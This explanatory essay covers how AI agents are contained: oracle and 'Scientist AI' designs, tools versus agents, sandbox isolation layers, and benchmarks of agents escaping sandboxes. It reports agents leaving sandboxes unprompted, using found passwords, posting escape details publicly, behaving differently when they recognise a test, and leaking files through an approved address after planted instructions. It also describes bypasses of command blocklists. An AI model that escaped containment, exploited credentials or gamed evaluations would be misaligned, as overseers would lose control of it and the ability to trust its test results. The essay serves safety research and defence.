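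A language model learns to continue human text, and may pick up human aims by doing so. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence about the people who wrote it. If a bank's chairman says that the bank is sound, the training data records that the chairman said so, and the system has to form its own estimate of whether it is true. It could learn that bank chairmen tend to say such things without learning to say them itself.

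Scientist AI would be trained only on a fixed set of data, so it would never be rewarded for what happened after people read its answers. It would also keep no memory between questions. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask it about an imaginary world in which nobody acts on its answer. The counterfactual oracle actually erases some answers so that nobody can act on them, whereas Scientist AI would only have to suppose that nobody does. This avoids having to erase answers but carries a risk. If the imaginary world contradicts what the system has learned, the probability it is asked for may be undefined, and then no answer counts as wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system with a hidden goal could exploit this.

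*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers hidden goals unlikely because the system prefers theories with short descriptions. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would divide that probability by 1,024. The paper also says this threat needs more research. A LessWrong comment on the paper objects that a sufficiently powerful system for forming hypotheses would probably form some about itself, and that mismatches between its picture of the world and reality could then work like persistent goals.

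In July 2026 a more formal argument followed from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They accept that a good predictor will be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, but deny that this gives it a preference among those effects. Their main result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

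If a large number of predictors were generated at random and grouped by how well they score on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

These figures are only illustrations. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, and few random predictors would give them. They argue that *C* is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. *C* seems harder to be sure of. Training is very good at finding rare, highly organised networks, and it would favour dangerous ones if the internal machinery that makes them dangerous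 also improved prediction. Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility, and their theorem holds only on the condition that there is no large effect of this kind.

The 2026 design handles the bank forecast differently from an ordinary oracle. Its predictor can estimate the chance of failure given that the regulator publishes a particular forecast. Both 5% and 99% would be consistent, and separate code, which people can inspect, would choose between them by an explicit rule. Before releasing a forecast, the system would also compare the risk of harm with and without the release, measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Publishing the 99% forecast would raise the log-odds of failure by about 7.5, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

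The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and one such mistake could be enough to start a bank run.

Much of Scientist AI has not been built yet. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). The 2026 safety case lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but does not give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The chip maker NVIDIA has donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to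 keep AI in check?* (November 2026) says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

LawZero has also published experiments in which ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their activations, and could often identify exactly which sentence was affected. One disturbance imitated a technique that developers use only in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use such signs to recognise that it is being trained. This matters for any oracle whose safety depends on how it behaved while its designers were scoring it.

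### Whether tools stay tools

Even a perfectly safe oracle would do little good if everyone preferred an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued from 2011 onwards that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. His main example, which Gwern quotes at length, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user is free to ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the last step of a program:

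| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would best achieve a result | Calculate which action would best achieve a result |
| Step 2 | Explain the calculation to the user | Carry out the action |

Karnofsky observed that in nearly all software, programmers can separate these steps and choose which version of step 2 to use. The tool version does not reward the program for what the user does next, so there is no reason to expect the program to trick anyone. According to a comment in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"?*, a tool tends to choose its answer separately from how it words that answer, so it does not phrase a prediction to make it come true.

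This describes Google Maps well, but a modern chatbot less well. A chatbot produces the content and wording of its answer in one process, and its developers have often trained it on human ratings of its answers. Such training rewards an answer for its effect on the reader, which is one reason chatbots flatter their users. A system can therefore act on the world only through text and still not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

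*Tools want to become agents*, a post by Armstrong, raises another difficulty. Suppose the regulator asks a tool for the best plan to prevent bank failures, using any of the regulator's resources. The tool itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this without any wish for power, because the plan is a good answer to the question.

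Gwern's own argument against tools has an economic part and a technical part. The economic part is that people slow machines down. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose a bank's software flags suspicious payments and a clerk decides whether to block them, and the clerk's decision takes up 90% of the time spent on each case. Even infinitely fast software would make the work only about 11% faster, and the bank can do better only by removing the clerk. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people played with the help of computers. The human partners improved the play at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

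Gwern's technical argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next will usually learn more than one that has to take what it is given. An agent can also do everything a tool can, because it can choose only to answer questions. Gwern concludes that the best agent will be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting does not help.

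That conclusion is only about ability and leaves out the harm from mistakes. An agent with access to a bank's payments system can do everything an adviser can, but it can also empty the accounts. If the agent saves the bank £1 million a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing a £200 million loss, the bank would be better off by an average of £1 million a year with an adviser that saved nothing.

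Many actions that help a system learn are harmless in themselves. Choosing which training example to study next or how long to work on a problem doesn't give a system access to outside resources such as bank accounts. Developers could allow these choices and still forbid the system to do anything in the outside world except answer questions. Scientific experiments also help a system learn, but they take place in the outside world. Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI would suggest the most informative experiments and people would carry them out after a safety check. This keeps most of the benefit in fields where an experiment takes weeks anyway, but not in programming, where an agent can run a hundred tests in the time a person takes to read one suggestion.

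The argument about speed is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A regulator who has a month to decide what to do about a bank loses almost nothing by reading the forecast before acting. The developer with the crashing billing program would lose most of the benefit if she had to copy every change and test result by hand.

The market has largely gone the way Gwern expected. The first widely used chatbots only answered questions, but by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling agents such as Codex and Claude Code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that building agents makes business sense because users want them. In September 2026 Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, about a series of serious incidents involving agents in the preceding months. Such incidents strengthen the safety argument for tools but do not remove their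 speed disadvantage.

Premise 4 is that a contained system is still worth having. This is true of answer-only systems when they are used for forecasts, medical research, mathematical proofs and many other tasks where a person has time to consider the answer. But that doesn't establish containment as *the* realistic safeguard, because an oracle doesn't protect anyone from an agent that a competitor builds. For most of the work that companies now give to agents, a system that can only answer questions lacks too much of what they are paying for. Premise 4 is easier to defend if the limits are mild enough to let the system act.

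Bengio has moved in this direction, telling the interviewer Rob Wiblin that Scientist AI is more compatible with agency than his earlier presentations had suggested. LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions. In such a system, the predictor would still only estimate probabilities, and the surrounding code would take actions whose estimated risk was low enough.

LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that could be added to other companies' models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, so no person would read most of the estimates before they took effect.

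## Sandboxes: how AI agents are confined in practice

A sandbox refuses any action outside fixed limits, unlike a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, points out that even a perfectly aligned model can do something dangerous if the system around it permits it. An attacker who takes over a model also gains nothing if that system refuses the action they attempt.

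### From a command to the kernel

Suppose the agent repairing the billing program asks to run the program's tests. The harness passes the command to the computer, which starts a test program. The test program then runs the billing program and all the libraries it uses. The agent may have changed some of this code, and strangers wrote the libraries. One short command can therefore set off thousands of actions that nobody could predict by reading it.

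The crudest safeguard compares the text of each command with a list of forbidden ones. It works badly because a forbidden command can usually be rewritten in many ways that have the same effect. Rashidi describes a tool called ShellSieve, in which a language model looks for ways around such lists and a sandbox tests whether they work. Its developers tried it on 1,709 lists from public software projects. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

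Stronger limits work at the level of the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program can calculate in its own memory, but to open a file, start another program or use the network, it has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call. Suppose that during the tests the billing program makes three such requests: to write a temporary file in the project folder, to open the developer's password file elsewhere on the disk, and to send data to an unfamiliar address. A good sandbox allows the first request and blocks the other two.

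### Five layers of isolation

Engineers can isolate the test program in several ways, which differ mainly in how much it still shares with the host (the computer it runs on).

| Layer | What the program shares with the host | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The kernel, and all files and connections that no rule forbids | The rules and the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel and the software that sets up the container |
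| Container with its own kernel layer | The kernel, but only through the extra layer | The extra layer, with the kernel behind it |
| Virtual machine | The physical machine | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |
| Separate hardware | Network links and whatever people carry across | Control of those links |

Process limits are rules that the kernel applies to one program and everything it starts. Claude Code sets them using Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux. Its default rules allow writing only in the workspace and deny network access, so the billing program can write its temporary file but cannot transmit data. The rules do allow reading, so the program could open the password file unless a further rule forbids it. According to course notes from Rutgers University, people easily misunderstand and misconfigure access rules, so even rules that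 help do not give high assurance.

A container gives a program its own view of the computer. SKAO's *How containers work*, a guide for software developers at a radio astronomy observatory, explains that containers rely on two features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces separate a container's programs, files and network connections from those outside it, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time the container can use. If the container holds only the project folder, a request for the password file fails because the file isn't there. The host's kernel still handles the request, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program out.

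Flaws have left even correctly configured containers vulnerable. Gravi (2026), in *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)*, lists three such flaws, catalogued in 2019, 2022 and 2024. One was in the kernel and two were in the software that sets up containers. Gravi still objects to the common saying that containers are not a security boundary, because people who repeat it rarely say what they are comparing containers with. Containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines but much better than no barrier at all.

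The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice ranks isolation on a scale from none to dedicated hardware, with containers in between. The NCSC warns that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox or its configuration. It therefore encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation and check them regularly, so even a well-configured container does not meet the advice on its own.

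gVisor adds one more layer by placing a program that acts as a kernel between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes far fewer requests of the real kernel, so the billing program has less chance to reach a flaw there. The extra work has a measurable cost in speed, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. All three of the billing program's requests go to that kernel, and the password file is not on the simulated disk. Even if the program took over the kernel, it would control only the virtual machine and would still have to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon runs customers' code in small virtual machines with software called Firecracker, and that several companies use the same approach for AI agents.

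With separate hardware, even a flaw in the hypervisor does not expose anyone else's work. For particularly high-risk activities, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust, with tools and information downloaded in advance. The developer could repair her billing program this way, but she would have to carry the project in and the corrected version out.

The order of these layers rests more on reasoning about how much code an attacker could reach than on measurement. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. *SideKernel* leaves the comparison between Seatbelt and virtual machines open, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but that kernel also enforces its rules. Configuration can reverse the order. A virtual machine with access to a developer's entire disk would protect her passwords less well than a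 container with access to only one folder.

Layers can also be nested, an approach the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers in *Sandboxing and AI*, with monitoring throughout. If an agent had a 1% chance of getting through each of two barriers, and the chances were independent, it would get through both only once in 10,000 attempts. But adding barriers around the machine won't stop data from leaving over a network connection that all of them permit.

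### Files, passwords and the network

Whatever the layer, someone has to decide what goes into the sandbox and what the agent can do with it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, offers three levels of access to a folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. If the developer made the folder of tests read-only, the coding agent could not pass the tests by deleting them.

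Rashidi cites a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The study proposes that the file system hold an agent's changes in a staging area and keep snapshots, so that people can correct mistakes afterwards.

Passwords are harder to leave out because some tasks need them, such as running tests that log in to a payment service. *Tracekit Box* describes a design in which the virtual machine holds only a placeholder for the password. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, runs outside the machine and inserts the real password into requests to exactly the right address. It blocks the placeholder and the password anywhere else in the traffic it reads, and removes the password from replies. The NCSC and NVIDIA also recommend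 this way of keeping secrets from agents.

An agent that never sees a password cannot disclose it, but may still be able to use the access the password gives. In this example, the agent could order a thousand refunds. The payment service would therefore need its own limit, such as an account that works only with test data.

For the network, the NCSC sets out four levels, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises:

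1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. The agent can reach only the destinations on an approved list, or allowlist.
3. The agent can reach only the service that runs its AI model.
4. The agent has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The NCSC advises organisations to block all connections by default and permit only those the task requires. The billing repair could run at level 3 if the fault is in the project's own code, but needs level 2 if the agent has to download a newer library. Level 4 rules out any model that its developer offers only over the internet.

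### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products shows how one company chooses among these options. Each product has a different kind of user and a different sandbox.

| | Temporary container (claude.ai) | Sandbox with human approval (Claude Code) | Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent's code runs | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The user's own computer, under process limits | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
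| What it could damage | The contents of the container | The local workspace | The folders that the user shares with it |
| Usefulness | No access to the user's files and no lasting workspace | Full work on software projects | Office work on chosen folders |
| Demands on the user | None | Must understand commands | No need to judge commands |
| Delay | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |

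The temporary container protects the user's computer best, because nothing runs on that computer. Anthropic's main concern with the container is protecting its own systems and keeping customers' data separate. The developer could still get help with her billing program, but she would have to upload the files and copy the corrected version back.

Claude Code at first relied on human approval alone. It could read files freely but had to ask before it edited one, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable because most users were developers who could understand the requests. Within weeks, the company saw approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests tend to stop examining them. Users approved about 93% of requests, and their attention declined as requests mounted up. The decline is stronger evidence of carelessness than the approval rate, which may have been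 high because most of the requests were harmless.

Adding the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the limits already made safe. This figure measures interruptions rather than safety, but a developer with fewer requests to review can examine each one far more carefully.

Sandboxing also makes stricter approval rules practical. NVIDIA recommends asking the user every time an agent wants to do something that breaks its isolation, and considers it inadequate to ask once and then allow repeats. This rule would worsen approval fatigue without a sandbox, but a sandbox might make such requests rare enough for people to read them.

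Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission roughly twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it worked. Anthropic doubts that this kind of supervision will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic also uses a separate model to screen the agent's commands. This classifier approves the safer ones and blocks about 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted. It also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent issued 1,000 commands and 20 were overeager, the classifier would block about 17 of those, miss about three and wrongly block about four others. Anthropic treats auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

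Claude Code's sandbox has another weakness: a program outside it controls whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval could cause a command to run outside the sandbox. In Claude Cowork's original design, no part of the system could exempt a command in this way. Anthropic chose the stricter design because office workers are less likely to know what a command will do.

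Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside its kernel, so they would still work if the agent took full control of the virtual machine. None of the six protects the user's chosen folder from an agent that has permission to change it.

### The leak through an approved address

A flaw in Claude Cowork shows that an approved list of destinations may only limit how an agent could leak what it reads, whereas Heaton argues that such a list prevents these leaks.

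Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's programming interface, through which other software uses Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. Someone outside the company reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send other files from the user's folder to a stranger's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed and let the files out because they were going to an approved address.

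Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry a grant of everything the agent could do at that address, whereas it had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. The address Cowork used to reach Claude also stored files for any customer. An administrator who approves five addresses with 40 functions each has approved 200 functions, but may be thinking about only the five addresses. In the billing example, a website from which the agent downloads libraries may also let anyone with an account publish files.

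Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the credential issued to that virtual machine. It placed the proxy inside the machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests.

Such a check requires a proxy that can read the traffic, which is normally encrypted. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for a developer's laptop that filters connections by the name of the destination without decrypting them. This keeps the proxy from handling the contents, but it cannot distinguish a download from an upload at the same site. A proxy that decrypts traffic gives finer control but handles private data and becomes another program that has to be secure.

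Anthropic built the faulty filter itself. The company reports that the standard parts of its sandboxes, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, have held, while the parts it built around them have had flaws. Engineers have had much longer to attack and repair widely used components. That record favors using standard parts, although an allowlist for a particular product will always need some decisions that nobody else has tested.

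### What isolation costs

Sandboxing can slow an agent only slightly. Firecracker starts a virtual machine in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If each start takes 0.2 seconds, a repair job with 30 commands would spend 6 seconds starting machines if every command ran in a new one, or 0.2 seconds if they all shared one. IsolateGPT, a research system that separates an agent's components from one another, added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries, according to Rashidi.

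Lost functions matter more to many users. *Steerability via constraints* reports that a virtual machine, preferred for its full isolation, was too cumbersome for work in which both the user and the agent needed the computer's graphics processor. The project used containers for that work, although programs were known to have escaped from containers before. It aimed for the best protection available on a single laptop without losing internet access and other features.

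Confinement can also make a product less reliable. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside, so Claude could still respond and help the user find the fault. The company says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and connections the agent's code can use. Anthropic also moved some of the agent's local tools outside, partly because they were harder to audit inside. Administrators now have to decide which of those tools to trust.

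Isolation can also block a company's security monitoring. Many companies install software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running, but not what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The NCSC wants organisations to have both strong isolation and near-real-time records of an agent's actions. A proxy outside the virtual machine can provide some of these records by logging every connection that crosses the boundary, even if it has no information about the program that made the connection.

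Tightening a sandbox can interrupt work for weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people during a test in the summer of 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests.

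### Which limits people can check

Premise 2, that people can set limits directly and check them, holds best for limits that remove something entirely. The developer can check these limits without a theory of how the model behaves. She can list the folders that a virtual machine can access and confirm that her password file is not in any of them. If she has turned off the network, she can run a program that tries several kinds of connection and see whether they all fail.

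Limits that permit some uses and forbid others are harder to check. Testing Cowork's allowlist would have shown that it blocked unknown addresses and passed approved ones, as its designers intended, but the rule they intended was itself mistaken. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on the rules' author being honest and doesn't address mistakes in writing the rules.

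The more settings a sandbox depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If there are 20 settings and someone gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that errors are independent and that every setting matters, but it is a reason to prefer designs with few settings and restrictive defaults.

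A limit can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run in Claude Code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings. Testing the sandbox only after start-up would not have revealed the problem.

Such tests cannot prove that a kernel or hypervisor has no flaws. Confidence in them comes mainly from how well they have withstood skilled attackers. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents offered as targets: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Rashidi notes that the rules excluded attacks that worked only if the user had switched off the permission checks.

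Official advice now treats checking as a continuing task. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that in October 2026 US agencies recommended that AI companies have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, and that they work more with independent auditors. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published the following month, adds that organisations should test their emergency shutdown procedures. Both sets of advice concern test environments, but agents in everyday use need repeated checks just as much, because an online tool, for example, can change after an administrator has approved it.

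People who buy a sandbox often can't make these checks themselves. Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust these products. He praises Anthropic's account as an exception. Anthropic has also published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so outsiders can inspect how it enforces its limits, but they would still have to check the settings on each computer where it runs.

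## Whether agents can leave a sandbox and whether they try

Premise 3 is that the AI system stays within the limits set for it. The risk that an agent leaves its sandbox depends partly on its ability to leave and partly on its propensity, meaning how often it leaves without being told to.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and shared it with only a limited group of partners. During testing, an early version showed that it was able to escape its sandbox when researchers told it to. It then posted information about what it had done on several obscure public websites, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*. Nobody had asked it to do so, so the posting is evidence of propensity.

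Researchers need separate tests for whether an agent can leave a sandbox and whether it tries to. To measure ability, they have to tell the agent to get out, because an agent that never tries gives no evidence of whether it could. To measure propensity, they must give the agent a reason to leave and an easy way out, but not tell it to leave. Without an easy way out, the agent might stay only because it could not find an exit.

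### How often agents escape when told to

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench to measure agents' ability to escape. Each of its 18 tasks puts an agent in a container with a known weakness that the researchers added. Some weaknesses are careless settings, such as excessive privileges. Others are documented flaws in the kernel or in the software that runs containers, which an administrator should have patched. The researchers give the agent a command line and tell it to escape, but don't tell it which weakness is present.

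An agent succeeds if it reads a file outside the container. The file and the container are both inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated from the researchers' own systems. Nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it.

Security experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take less than half an hour, and the hardest would take one to two hours. Each model attempted each task five times and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

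Overall, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both did well on the careless settings, succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, and never succeeded at levels 4 or 5.

Success depended heavily on how many tokens a model could use. Each time this limit grew by the same factor, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly. If one run has a 20% chance of success, five independent runs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success.

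Marchand and colleagues soon had to update the paper. They gave newer models up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. It failed in 14 runs, so assuming the usual five runs per task, it succeeded in 76 of 90, or about 84%. The larger budget probably explains part of the improvement over Opus 4.5, but not all of it, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the same budget and failed in 31 runs. Mythos Preview was announced less than five months after Opus 4.5 was released.

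In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox while attacking it. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable if someone investigates the crash, but where software restarts crashed containers automatically, the agent might get another attempt.

The benchmark does not completely separate ability from willingness. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens, which Opus 4.5 never did. Some of GPT-5.2's low score may therefore reflect unwillingness, and a user with a more persuasive prompt, or an attacker who removed its refusal training, might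 get better results.

### What this implies for a well-kept sandbox

The chance that an agent can escape from a particular sandbox is roughly:

P(escape) = P(usable weakness) × P(success, given a weakness)

SandboxEscapeBench adds a weakness to every container, so it measures how often agents can exploit a weakness, not how often containers have one. Mythos Preview's 84% success rate therefore doesn't mean that it could escape from 84% of the containers in use. The rate is almost no help in predicting whether it could escape from a container with correct settings and current software, where it would have to find a flaw that nobody had documented. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout in the original experiments used a flaw that was already public.

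The benchmark still gives some reason to worry that agents can leave a sandbox. While Marchand and colleagues were building it, models found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login credentials. If specialists in sandbox security leave such openings by accident, ordinary software teams probably do too. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on a standard container alone.

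A stronger barrier with current software may not be enough either. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), the security company Trail of Bits reported that an OpenAI model told to escape from an ordinary virtual machine did so three times, eventually through previously unknown flaws. The model failed to escape from a minimal virtual machine designed for security.

Monitoring could help defenders, since an agent may need hours of conspicuous activity to find a way out. But the agents in SandboxEscapeBench had no web search or long-term memory, and Marchand and colleagues expect that more sophisticated agents might do better.

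### How often agents leave when nobody tells them to

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of whether agents try to leave a sandbox, which Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. Siren puts an agent in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and gives it a routine task. Something outside the sandbox, such as a password, a file or a simulated internet service, would help it finish the task, but nobody tells the agent that it may leave. A second sandbox with no outside connection surrounds the first, so the agent cannot harm real systems (Slashdot, *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving*, 2026).

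Siren separates three kinds of behaviour. Suppose the coding agent from earlier sections can't run one of the billing program's tests because it has no password for the payment service. A mistake in the sandbox's setup lets the agent open the developer's password file.

- **Reaching outside:** The agent opens the password file, or tries to.
- **Using what it finds:** The agent logs in to the payment service with the developer's password.
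- **Misaligned use:** The agent logs in although no reasonable reading of its task would allow it. If the developer had told it to use any account on her computer, the same login might be justified.

Anthropic tested six models in more than 1,700 scenarios, without the safeguards it adds to its products. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the four newest (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5) reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. The rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6% for these four models, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, the two older models.

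Faisal reports that in a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

The newest models therefore seem to explore much more often than they exploit. At most about 8% of the scenarios in which they reached outside ended in misaligned use, based on the highest rate of misaligned use and the lowest rate of reaching outside. Exploration can still do harm. For example, an agent that opens a file of customers' medical records has breached their privacy even if it then closes the file and reports the mistake.

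*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better. The company had added examples of respecting boundaries to its training, which O'Rahilly said could be a driving factor in a *Wired* interview quoted by Slashdot. O'Rahilly also said that the models reason about whether to give in to temptation, which may help the more intelligent ones resist it.

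### Rules, reports and checks

Anthropic tried three ways to reduce these rates. The first was to describe the sandbox in the agent's instructions and state six rules, one of which was to stop and say so if the agent lacked something it needed. The second was a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which gave the agent an alternative to exploiting a weakness or giving up on the task. The third was Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model checks actions before they run. The evidence on auto mode comes from replays of recorded runs, described in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026).

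| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stating the rules | Models were 68–96% less likely to reach outside |
| A tool for reporting weaknesses | The rate of reaching outside fell by 7–33 percentage points |
| Checking actions before they run | Auto mode blocked 96–100% of cases of misaligned use |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios; misaligned use fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

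杨 reports that, with the rules alone, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. This suggests that much of their earlier behaviour came from uncertainty about what they were allowed to do. Faisal's results from other changes to the instructions also support this. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. The rate fell by 23–26 points in five of the six models after the removal of text that gave the agent wide powers on its machine or asked for a thorough search and a list of everything it had looked at.

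A developer might easily write such text without intending to let the agent leave the sandbox. For example, a developer who writes "Do whatever you need to on this machine" may only want the agent not to ask permission for every command.

The figures for auto mode need more caution. O'Rahilly and Kaviani used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it, so auto mode may do worse on scenarios unlike Siren's. A replay also can't show whether an agent would give up after a refusal or try another route that the checking model might not recognise. Finally, zero cases in about 1,700 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2 in 1,000 in similar situations, and the rate could be higher because many of the scenarios share the same 26 sandboxes.

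Siren's results show that clear rules help when a sandbox has a hole. They don't support Faisal's conclusion that such rules do more to contain agents than any sandbox, because Siren didn't test a sandbox without a hole. Anthropic itself warns that these measures do not replace correct settings and patches.

Telling an agent the rules is also not containment, because it works only through the model's trained tendency to follow instructions. An attacker could plant an instruction to ignore the rules. Siren's scenarios don't test this, because they tempt the agent without putting an attacker in control of it.

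### Agents that recognise a test

If an agent realises that Siren is a test, it may behave differently from how it would in real use. This matters much more for measuring whether agents try to escape than whether they can. An agent told to break out already knows that it is being tested, and knowing this doesn't make it able to escape.

Claude models often seem to recognise tests. In Anthropic's general behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, another model examined signs of what Mythos 5.2 was representing internally. It judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed behaviour, or whether it made the model behave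 better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can make it cheat much less. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a coding environment where it could cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerned cheating rather than leaving a sandbox.

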